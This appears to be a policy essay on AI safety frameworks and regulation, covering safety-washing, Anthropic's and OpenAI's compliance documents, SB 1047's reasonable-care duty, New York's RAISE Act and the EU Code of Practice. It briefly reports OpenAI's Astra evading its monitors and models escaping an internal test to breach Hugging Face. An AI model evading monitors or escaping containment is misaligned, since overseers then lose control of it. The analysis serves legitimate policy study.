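A more basic objection is that a safety property can improve with capability and still be worth having. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues reply that such improvements will arrive anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that larger models won't solve. They add that the same gains in capability make models more useful to someone building a weapon, so a better truthfulness score doesn't mean overall risk has fallen. This is a good argument against advertising the score as safety progress, but a weaker one against the benchmark itself, which could still help a customer choose between two models.

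Later work suggests that better-designed tests can separate the two. MASK, the test xAI uses for its limit on lying, measures honesty separately from accuracy. The 2025 MASK paper, which Ren co-wrote, found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

The capability evaluations in safety frameworks are less open to this form of safety-washing. They test for dangerous abilities, so a more capable model gets a worse result, as the WMDP figure shows. A developer that wants a flattering score has to weaken the test. Claims about honesty, alignment or good judgement deserve more suspicion.

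### Anthropic's two documents

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it welcomed the prospect that developers would be "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks". It cited its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as an example of the existing practices the bill would formalise. A reader could reasonably have expected the RSP to become the enforceable document.

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) for SB 53 and kept the RSP voluntary. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major technology company to release a plan for the law.

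| | RSP in force in December 2025 | FCF |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Capability levels at which a model needs stronger protection | Tiers of capability for each kind of risk |
| Safeguards | A safety target and types of safeguard for each threshold | An "approach to mitigations"; Gallagher found no binding safeguard attached to the tiers |
| Duty to halt | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Anthropic's summary mentions none |
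| Legal force | Voluntary | Enforceable under SB 53 |

In a May 2025 report, Anthropic described how its Responsible Scaling Policy worked in practice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the company could release it under its weaker safeguards standard. A model that reached the threshold would need the stronger standard, which makes misuse harder and protects the model from theft. This difference in safeguards matters most because an outsider could use it to trace a test result to a required response.

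Anthropic had reaffirmed the duty to halt when it revised the RSP in October 2024, in an announcement reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*.

Gallagher calls the FCF "significantly thinner" than the RSP. She describes the result as a "dual-track system" in which the detailed promises are voluntary and the binding document is "vague and discretionary". She thinks that if the most safety-conscious company responds to a law by committing to as little as it can, the rest of the industry will do the same.

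Anthropic, by contrast, said that much of the FCF evolved from practices it had followed for years, and that the RSP would continue to set out what it considered best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". It also praised SB 53 for leaving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures.

There are ordinary reasons to keep two documents. OpenAI, which made the same choice five months later, explains that its voluntary Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and doesn't depend on the law's computing thresholds. But that doesn't explain why the legal document should omit what each tier requires. In November, METR (2025) drafted an example compliance framework that describes "the mitigations required at each risk tier". METR offers its drafts as illustrations, not recommendations, but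 this one shows that a compliance framework can include these requirements.

Whether the FCF counts as safety-washing depends on how Anthropic presents it. The company's announcement labelled the FCF and the RSP accurately, so readers could tell which one was voluntary. It would be misleading to suggest that the detailed commitments in the voluntary RSP had the legal force of the FCF. Anthropic came close to this when it wrote, after a passage describing the RSP, that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". About two months later, it openly dropped its commitment to pause. SB 53 didn't require it to do so openly, because the commitment was in the RSP.

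Mowshowitz's conclusion that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment" goes too far, because the new version includes pledges about competitors' safeguards, but Anthropic can rewrite the policy whenever it likes. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the RSP since 2023, five of them from roughly the first seven months of 2026.

### Promising less once a promise is enforceable

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as turning "the patchwork of self-regulation" into a statutory system, but the law lets each developer decide which of its own promises go into its framework.

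A company has reason to leave a promise out of its compliance document even if it fully intends to keep it. Suppose it wants an outside laboratory study before every release, makes six releases a year, and has a 10% chance each time that the study won't finish in time. If the study were a legal promise, the company would have a 47% chance of at least one violation within the year, whereas a voluntary goal would bring it praise and, in most years, a good record.

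A company's lawyers can make a commitment harder to break by changing its verbs. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" and that this "may include" independent evaluators. Such a promise would be almost impossible to break. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the document and decides which are needed, although the Safety Advisory Group and other senior staff can propose them.

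The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* gives three examples of possible violations: failing to publish or update a framework, failing to make the required disclosures, and failing to report an incident. A company could avoid all three with good paperwork. ZwillGen, another law firm, warned that misleading statements could now lead to civil liability, and expected large developers to compile their policies into one framework. Anthropic and OpenAI instead wrote a second document, which reduced their exposure to liability.

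Enforceability can't be the whole explanation, because many frameworks were vague before any state could enforce them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve frameworks from the month before SB 53 took effect, found that discretionary language limited what regulators could verify. It concluded that the documents might work better as internal tools than as a way to hold companies to account. Some of this language carried over into the legal documents, but that doesn't explain why they lack firm promises the same companies had already made elsewhere. In March 2025, METR (2025) had listed conditions for halting deployment among the common elements of companies' voluntary plans.

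### Other developers' legal frameworks

OpenAI's legal framework follows the same pattern as Anthropic's, and the company openly says it is meant to meet "baseline legal requirements". The framework's halting clause depends on what counts as "acceptable" risk, and METR noted in its March 2025 comparison that there was no consensus on this.

xAI initially did the opposite, carrying its 50% limit on lying into the framework it wrote for SB 53. A cautious lawyer would surely have objected, because one of its models had already exceeded the limit. xAI's removal of the limit after six months in force fits the theory that firms retreat from promises once they carry penalties, but its latest published result was well within the limit, so fear of an imminent fine is an unlikely motive.

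There is less evidence about Google and Meta. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that both companies, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision-makers. These findings don't establish that Google or Meta removed stronger promises to reduce their legal risk.

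### A thin promise the state can enforce

Defenders of the two-document approach can argue that a few enforceable promises are worth more than many unenforceable ones. Suppose a company promises ten safeguards in a voluntary policy and three in a legal framework, and it keeps the legal promises 95% of the time. The legal framework then yields 2.85 safeguards on average. The voluntary policy yields fewer than that if the company keeps less than 28.5% of its voluntary promises.

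OpenAI's legal framework contains some useful but modest promises. OpenAI commits to setting scores in advance that would indicate a model may have reached a threshold. It also commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. California's Attorney General could demand those records, and it would be much easier to prove that they were missing than that OpenAI had failed to take "appropriate" precautions. An investigator could also compare the stated reasons with what happened later.

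Companies can also keep their voluntary document alongside the legal one. If every published promise were enforceable, they might publish fewer. According to Williams and Freund, the third version of the RSP introduced a detailed list of non-binding safety goals and reports on overall risk that go beyond what Anthropic publishes with each model. Anthropic would probably not have published such a list of goals if missing one meant a fine. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could arguably cover a false description of the company's current safeguards wherever it appears, including in the voluntary policy. A sincere promise to pause in future is different, because changing one's mind later doesn't make the original statement false.

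This defence of thin legal documents is reasonable for routine safeguards, but it fails for the promises that matter most under competitive pressure. Anthropic abandoned its voluntary duty to pause before it ever had to act on it, and according to Gallagher, the company's legal framework has no binding safeguard that could replace that duty. An average over ten safeguards hides this problem because a company is most likely to drop the most expensive one.

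The law is partly to blame. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates SB 53 "vague" on both safety and accountability and concludes that it provides only "disclosure of intentions". The conclusion about intentions is fair, although the analysis uses its own list of ten principles and some of them, such as the handling of training data, have little to do with the law's purpose. New York requires a description "in detail", which will test whether stricter wording produces firmer promises.

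### Signs an outsider can check

An outsider can start by asking what result would have stopped or delayed a release. xAI's limit on lying made this clear, even though the company ignored the limit. Outsiders couldn't tell from Grok 4.6's score on the virology test, because xAI didn't publish the threshold. If a developer can't name a worse score that would have changed its decision, the test wasn't controlling the release, even if it measured the danger well.

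Results that embarrass the developer are also some evidence that it is not choosing what to report for publicity. For example, OpenAI disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, and xAI disclosed that it had tested refusals only in English. A report with only good news might describe a safe model, but a reader can't distinguish that from selective publication unless the developer listed its tests beforehand.

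To check a claimed safety improvement, a reader needs to know whether the safety measure can change independently of capability. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. Without that figure, a reader could rank a developer's last five models on a general benchmark and see whether the safety scores follow the same order. The two orders would match exactly by chance only 1 time in 120. Even an exact match wouldn't prove that the benchmark only measures capability, since a company's safety training may improve over the same period as its models. Testing one model with and without the new safety method would be more informative, because its underlying capability would be nearly the same in both tests.

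## Whether "reasonable care" is too vague to obey

A duty of reasonable care would answer much of the complaint about self-defined tests, because a court could find a developer's plan careless even if the developer followed it. Industry groups reply that no developer can know beforehand what a court will find. California's legislature argued over this point in 2024 while considering SB 1047, and changed the bill's central standard twice before passing it.

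### Three versions of the duty

Under the bill's March 20, 2024 version, a developer had to determine before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model would have a hazardous capability, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. If it could, it had to certify that finding, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). A developer that couldn't make the finding had to adopt a list of safeguards, and could not begin training if an unreasonable risk remained. The bill forgave honest mistakes if the developer reported them in time and stopped operating the model until it complied.

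By June the standard had become "reasonable assurance". According to a California State Assembly analysis, every covered developer needed a safety protocol that provided reasonable assurance that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol also had to identify specific tests sufficient to provide that assurance. The bill said that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", but did not say what it does mean.

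Senator Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" in amendments announced on August 15. Calvin, who then worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm. The new standard depends on what a developer does rather than how confident it can be about its model. A developer that ran every test a careful firm would run, and still couldn't tell whether its model was dangerous, would have lacked assurance but might have taken reasonable care in its testing. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) concluded that the change probably meant less rigour in safety and more legal certainty.

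### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Before training, a developer had to write and publish a protocol with a testing procedure that took "reasonable care to evaluate" whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological or chemical weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

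Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing such harm and take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer also had to consider what the model could do after someone else modified it.

Starting in 2026, an independent auditor would have been the first outsider to judge the developer's compliance each year. Anthropic (2024) noted in an August letter that the audit covered all of the bill's requirements, including the reasonable care language. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred, but could seek the main civil penalties only for a violation that had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30%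 for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, that is $10 million and $30 million, plus damages.

The bill listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and called them "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of comparably powerful models
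- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks

The emphasis on judging developers after harm came partly from a developer, Anthropic, which asked the legislature in July 2024 to replace "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with a "deterrence model". Brookings thought the resulting amendment significantly reduced the protection the bill offered.

### The case that nobody could comply with confidence

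Opponents argued that the field had no settled practice, that the harm might come through a stranger's misuse, that a jury would judge the developer afterwards, and that the penalties were large. They concluded that a developer could not know beforehand whether it was complying.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with holdings in nearly 100 AI companies, complained in a letter of August 2 that there were no standardised metrics or benchmarks for assessing AI safety. This would make compliance difficult for businesses and auditors. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, agreed. She wrote in a letter that the standardised evaluations a developer would need to identify a dangerous model with confidence did not yet exist (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

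The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) objected in April that developers would face liability for failing to foresee and block "any conceivably harmful use of their models by others". It kept this objection after the August amendments. CalChamber's *Floor Alert*, which the Computer & Communications Industry Association posted on its website, asked whether a developer could ever reasonably go ahead with a model if it could not "totally eliminate" the possibility of a critical harm through a third party. A coalition of policy and industry groups made a similar complaint in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), quoting members of Congress who thought it unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what users do.

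In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng described how a developer could release a model with safeguards they consider reasonable. A few years later, when views on AI have shifted, an aggressive prosecutor could persuade a jury that those safeguards were not reasonable. Ng thought this prospect would lead some developers not to release their most advanced products.

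Large penalties make the uncertainty riskier for developers. CalChamber calculated in April that penalties of 10% and 30% of development costs could amount to many millions of dollars, and warned that a court could order a developer to delete its model. Andreessen Horowitz accepted that litigation could eventually clarify the law but expected developers to hold back in the meantime. It also argued that the bill might be unconstitutional because a law must give fair notice of what it forbids.

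These critics were responding to different versions of the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists an amended version dated August 19, and letters written before that date address one of the two older standards. Ng's essay is undated, but it describes the perjury rule and five-member board of the "reasonable assurance" version.

| Standard | Period in 2024 | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | March version | CalChamber, April |
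| "Reasonable assurance" | June to mid-August | Ng; Andreessen Horowitz, August 2; Lofgren, August 7 |
| "Reasonable care" | From August 19 | CalChamber's floor alert; the R Street Institute coalition, August 27 |

The August amendments met some of these objections by removing the penalty of perjury and the explicit references to shutting down or deleting a model as court remedies. CalChamber's question about third parties also has a fairly simple answer, because the final text prohibited only unreasonable risks. CalChamber compared developers to engine makers who would be "automatically" liable if someone built a dangerous vehicle around their engine. That describes strict liability, under which a company pays damages however careful it was, and SB 1047 did not impose it. In a letter of August 19, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) also published, congressional opponents acknowledged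 the "additional flexibility and clarity" but still opposed the bill. The amendments did not create a settled practice or address Ng's worry about a future jury.

### The reply that developers already owe this duty

In July, Wiener (2024) argued in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whatever the model had cost to train. SB 1047 would let only the Attorney General sue, and only over the largest models. The bill's supporters repeated the argument after the wording changed. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* calls reasonable care "an extremely common legal standard" and points out that people who fail to meet it must already pay for the foreseeable harm they cause. California's Civil Code has a general rule that makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care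 or skill".

Andreessen Horowitz answered that existing liability was narrower than Wiener suggested. Most software comes with a contract, and California courts generally do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses that a contract covers. This is a fair point about a business customer that loses money, but the victims of a biological attack would have physical injuries and no contract with the developer. It is less clear how far a developer is liable to strangers for its users' crimes, and SB 1047 would have settled part of that question.

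Supporters also stressed that the standard doesn't require certainty. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, wrote that reasonable care balances costs against benefits, and that no developer would have to prove its model safe. He thought developers would prefer this standard to the alternatives, a government checklist of tests or strict liability. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, an AI developer, listed "clarifying the standard of care" among the bill's benefits, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

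The constitutional argument was probably the opponents' weakest. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties under an antitrust law whose limits depended on what was reasonable. Justice Holmes wrote that the law is full of cases in which "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree that a jury later judges. The final version of SB 1047 carried no criminal penalties, and courts generally tolerate more vagueness in civil laws.

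But the standard is still hard to follow in practice, despite its age. The hundreds of years of precedent that Brookings pointed to can help a court judge carelessness, but they don't specify how many attempts a developer should give a model at breaking into a simulated network. Drivers can follow a duty of reasonable care because they also have speed limits, road signs and a shared sense of what careful driving looks like.

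Wiener answered Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) by citing draft federal guidance and the safety commitments developers had made at a summit in Seoul. He added that a legislature waiting for completely clear standards would never legislate. That is a good reason to accept some uncertainty, but by giving it Wiener conceded that the uncertainty exists.

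### When a $50 million test is worth its cost

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore. The court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand compared the burden of the precaution with the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. Under this test, a company must take a precaution if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents.

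Suppose a thorough test costs $50 million and would help prevent a disaster that would cause $1 billion in losses. The cost is 5% of the loss, so the developer owes the test only if it cuts the chance of the disaster by more than five percentage points. A cut from 8% to 2% would prevent an expected loss of $60 million, so the developer would have to run the test. A cut from 8% to 4% would prevent an expected loss of $40 million, so skipping the test would not be negligent.

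The cost and the size of the loss are fairly easy to estimate, but the change in probability is not. In the earlier example, giving the model its full computing time raised the chance of detecting a dangerous model from 24% to 87%, a gain of 63 percentage points. Suppose this improvement costs the extra $50 million. Suppose also that a dangerous model without the safeguard would cause the disaster half the time, and that the safeguard is cheap and always works. The benefit then depends on how likely the model was to be dangerous in the first place:

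| Chance that the model is dangerous | Cut in the chance of disaster | Expected loss prevented | Does the developer owe the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 points | $16 million | No |
| 10% | 3.2 points | $32 million | No |
| 20% | 6.3 points | $63 million | Yes |
| 40% | 12.6 points | $126 million | Yes |

A developer would need to know roughly how dangerous its model was to decide whether it had to run the test that measures the danger. Two careful engineers could agree on the law and the cost of the test but disagree about whether the test was required, because one put the risk at 10% and the other at 20%.

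The disagreement matters less when the possible loss is larger. For a $100 billion catastrophe, the same test is worth its cost if it reduces the chance by more than 0.05 percentage points. An expert who expected a reduction of half a point and one who expected ten points would both say that the developer should run it. An opponent who disagrees has to argue that the probability of a catastrophe is close to zero. The R Street Institute coalition came near to this in 2024 when it called the harms "entirely theoretical". That position has become much harder to defend for cyberattacks since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, though nobody has a comparable record for estimating the chance of a biological catastrophe.

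Courts rarely do this arithmetic explicitly. Under California's standard instructions, jurors decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, does name Hand's three factors in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*: the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions. SB 1047 would have directed courts to similar evidence by having them consider how rigorously the developer had investigated the risk. A developer with a documented and defensible estimate of 10% would have been in a better position than one that had never made an estimate.

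### The tugboats without working radios

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed weather reports that would have led a prudent captain to take shelter. The tugs' owner argued that most coastal tugs did not carry radios. Judge Learned Hand rejected this defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). He accepted that common practice is often a good guide to reasonable care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He concluded that the courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

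This rule matters for the race to the bottom because a developer could not excuse a weak test by pointing out that its rivals' tests were equally weak. SB 53 does not penalize two developers that both plan light tests and run them. Under a duty of reasonable care, either could be liable if its model caused harm, and neither would gain much protection from the other's carelessness. SB 1047 took a similar approach by making comparison with other developers relevant but not conclusive. Falling standards would still have helped a careless developer somewhat, because its protocol would have looked "comparable" to more of the others.

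The rule is easiest to apply to precautions that take little money or effort. The tugs needed only an inexpensive radio. xAI's refusal tests may be a modern equivalent, because the company had a set of harmful prompts in six languages but ran only the English ones until late 2025. Even if every other developer had also tested only in English, a court could reasonably ask why nobody had used the other five. The rule would be much harder to apply to a slow and inconclusive laboratory trial like the one Anthropic supported.

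*The T.J. Hooper* also strengthens the industry's complaint, because it means common practice is not a complete defence. A developer can't get certainty by copying its competitors, and could lose in court even if its tests match the best in the industry. Legislators can reduce this uncertainty by protecting developers that pass an approved audit, but someone must then decide which audits are good enough.

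### Proving carelessness after a disaster

The Attorney General would have had to prove that a developer was careless, which requires evidence from inside the company. SB 1047 would have made much of that evidence available. Developers would have had to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, keep the records for as long as the model was available plus five years, and give the Attorney General the unredacted protocol and audit report on request.

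Causation would have been harder to prove. Suppose an attacker asks three companies' models for help with a weapon, reads several textbooks and recruits a chemist. The bill covered only harm that a model had caused or "materially enabled". In their summary, the bill's supporters expected judges to ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. The bill exempted harm from information that was already reasonably accessible to the public, but didn't count other frontier models as public sources. A developer could still have argued that its own release made no difference because a competitor's equally careless model would have given the same help.

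Weak proof also reduces the incentive to test. If a developer's $50 million test would prevent an expected loss of $60 million, but a court would hold the developer responsible only half the time, the test saves it $30 million in expected damages. A developer that cared only about money would skip the test, even though the law required it. A more cautious company might instead run tests that the law did not require, for fear of an unpredictable verdict.

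Hindsight makes such verdicts more likely. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people to judge whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those who judged before the event thought a flood too unlikely to justify further precautions. When others considered similar evidence after a flood, a majority found the decision not to take further precautions negligent. Jurors are supposed to judge what was reasonable at the time, but they find it difficult to ignore their knowledge of the disaster.

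Good evidence therefore supports Ng's objection. But it applies to every company doing dangerous work, and SB 1047 would have given AI developers some protection that other defendants lack. A yearly audit report, written before anyone knew of a disaster, would be useful evidence of what had seemed careful at the time. Earlier versions of the bill would also have required the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions. Legislators removed the division from the bill in August after complaints about its cost and power, and the supporters' summary does not list jury instructions among the duties transferred to another agency.

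The Hugging Face breach illustrates how the standard might have worked. The ban on release would not have applied, because it exempted reasonable evaluation and the models escaped during an internal test. But developers also had to take reasonable care, starting before training, to keep their models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. A prosecutor could have argued that a careful company would not reduce safeguards during a hacking test without stronger isolation. OpenAI could have replied that such a test needs reduced safeguards, and that its models had used a software flaw nobody knew about. Security experts could have testified about what isolation would have cost and whether other laboratories used it. The prosecutor would still have had to connect the breach to a risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage, which might have been harder to prove.

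### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and size. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model worked in a high-risk setting and applied "stringent standards" even to basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

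Newsom did not mention reasonable care or call the bill vague when he vetoed SB 1047. His demand for evidence overlaps with Lofgren's complaint about immature science, but a bill can be clear even if it rests on too little evidence. He agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols and that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. The bill's opponents had told him it was vague, and that argument may have influenced him privately, but his stated reasons don't support the claim that he vetoed the bill because developers could not understand it.

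### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

The New York legislature tried a shorter version of the same duty in 2025. The original RAISE Act prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical ...". It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or a model's own criminal conduct. The developer with the thirty-machine network would have had to decide whether eight successes in twenty attempts made the risk unreasonable, and could not have relied on its own threshold to do so.

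The deal that Governor Hochul and legislators reached in December 2025 left out the ban on releasing unsafe models. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to SB 53. Legislators won back a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a requirement to describe safety measures in detail.

Vagueness played a clearer part in New York than in California, since Hochul had objected that the Act's obligations were not specific enough. But its effect is hard to separate from the other pressures on the negotiations. Hochul's use of California's text suggests that she also wanted the two states' laws to match, and Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed technology and venture capital firms for trying to write their own safety laws.

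### What replaced the open-ended duties

In both California and New York, the open-ended duty failed and a self-defined one became law. A California State Senate press release described SB 53 as codifying voluntary commitments that developers had already made. The claim that opposition to open-ended duties left the weak ones in place is right to that extent. The claim that vagueness was the reason has some support in New York but little in California.

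The new laws moved the vagueness from the statute into documents that developers write. Developers would have had to worry about what a court might mean by "reasonable" under SB 1047, whereas SB 53 leaves the Attorney General to work out what a developer meant by words like "appropriate", which the developer can choose to suit itself. OpenAI benefited from this kind of ambiguity in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, when it called its own framework's wording unclear.

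California could have imposed demanding duties without making them unclear. SB 1047 required a protocol to state its requirements "in an objective manner" and in enough detail for a third party to check whether the developer had followed them. It also required developers to keep replicable test records. Both requirements would have directly addressed the complaint about unfalsifiable commitments, and neither depended on the meaning of reasonable care. Legislators could have put both in SB 53 without the open-ended duty or the ban on release.

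The developers also did not fully escape the reasonable care standard, because ordinary negligence law still applies to them. But a California jury in a negligence case would have to decide without the yearly audit reports that SB 1047 would have provided.

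## Whether "state of the art" is too vague to obey

A developer that must meet the state of the art, like one that owes reasonable care, can't be sure beforehand that an official will accept its choice of test. The EU has done more to reduce this uncertainty than California did in 2024. The AI Act doesn't define "state of the art", but in July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that defines the term and describes how a developer can comply.

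*From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief by Prović and Lisa Soder (2025), explains why the EU split the work this way. Legislators chose broad phrases so that the Act would last, which left companies needing more detail. European standards bodies normally supply it, but that can take years, and the duties were due to start in August 2025. Thirteen experts therefore drafted the Code in eleven months, with contributions from more than 1,000 participants. Prović works for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, but the views in the brief are the authors' own.

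The Code is voluntary. Its signatories include OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, which both signed within about a week of publication. The chapter that covers testing, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, applies only to models with systemic risk.

### Three readings of the phrase

"State of the art" could mean the best method anyone knows, the best method that some developer uses, or the method that most developers use. These are the same while every developer tests well, but they differ once developers start to cut back on testing.

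Suppose five developers each spend 200 hours on a test for dangerous hacking ability, and nobody knows of a better test. Then some of them cut the test to 50 hours, which makes it less likely to detect a danger. The number of hours that the law requires depends on the reading:

| Developers that have cut to 50 hours | Best method known | Best method in use | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 | 200 |
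| Two | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Four | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| All five | 200 | 50 | 50 |

If "state of the art" means the usual method, the standard drops to 50 hours as soon as most developers have cut back. The four that did so now comply, and the fifth is spending 150 hours more than it has to. If it means the best method in use, the fifth developer keeps the standard at 200 hours and the other four are in breach. But if the fifth also cuts to 50, the standard falls to 50 and all five comply. If it means the best method known, the standard stays at 200 hours whatever the developers do, so only this reading supplies the legal minimum that would stop a race to the bottom.

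The Code comes closest to that reading. Its glossary defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods "accepted amongst providers" of these models as those that "best assess and mitigate systemic risks at any given point in time". Developers could lower best practice by agreeing that 50 hours is enough, but that agreement would not lower the forefront of research. They could still slow its progress if they stopped looking for better tests.

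The stricter standard applies to only part of the Code. Many measures require only what is "appropriate", which best practice can satisfy, though a recital says this will often mean at least the state of the art. The Code explicitly requires model evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art".

A developer that cuts its test to 50 hours has not necessarily broken the Code, because it may have automated the work and found just as much. The Code treats a more efficient method with equal or better results as an advance in the state of the art. But the developer must record why it chose the method and give that record to the AI Office on request. The glossary doesn't bind a court interpreting the Act itself, though Prović expects the Code to show how the Commission will probably read the Act.

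### What signatories agree to test

Every signatory must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Several companies' voluntary plans leave one of them out. A signatory must complete a full assessment before it releases a model and run lighter tests during development, at points it chooses and justifies.

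The most useful requirement is that the developer's testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers they are worried about, and must give the model the tools it would have in expected use. This would rule out the half-budget version of the thirty-machine test if a serious attacker would use the full budget. In the earlier example, going from half the budget to the full budget raised the chance of detecting a dangerous model from 24% to 87%.

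The tests must also produce results that are accurate, reproducible by other researchers, and a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. By the time it releases the model, the developer normally sends the AI Office a report with all the relevant results, an explanation of how it ran and scored each test, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. An official could see from these samples that a model had failed a hacking task because the software crashed or because the model refused to try.

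A signatory must update the report when a model's abilities change materially, for example because the model gets more computing power per answer. If the signatory made the change deliberately, it must finish a new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. Under a rule like this, the dispute over Google's Deep Think mode would have been about whether the model's abilities had changed materially, and much less about whether Deep Think counted as a new model.

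These measures still don't specify how many machines the network should have, how many attempts the model should get or what score is too high. The Code is more precise about protecting a model from theft, where it describes one kind of attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A similar description of the attacker in a hacking test would give developers a much better idea of the budget they need. Prović notices a comparable gap in the section on safeguards, which requires state-of-the-art measures without naming them.

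### External evaluators and the two exceptions

With two exceptions, signatories must also have qualified outsiders test the model before release. These evaluators can't depend on the developer financially or be under its control, and they must get adequate access, time and computing power.

A developer doesn't need external evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and must not create a materially different danger. If the earlier model broke into the thirty-machine network eight times and a cheaper new one does so six times, the developer can probably use this exception, but not if the new one succeeds twelve times. A company releasing its most capable model should therefore rarely qualify. One weakness is that the earlier model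 may have been on the market before the Code existed, so nobody may have been required to assess it under these rules.

The other exception covers a developer that looks for evaluators and can't find any. It must start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and explain the failure in its report to the AI Office. It must also treat the lack of outside testing as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is easier to abuse, because the developer judges which evaluators are qualified and how much the extra uncertainty matters.

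### What the companies objected to

Some of the clearest objections are in papers that companies sent to German ministries. Two of these papers don't name their authors, but the German parliament's lobby register does. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* to the economy ministry on April 8, 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). Google's German subsidiary sent *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which concerns the second draft, to the finance ministry on February 17, according to Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). A week earlier, Microsoft had sent the economy ministry its own comments on the second draft, *Key opportunities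 for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*.

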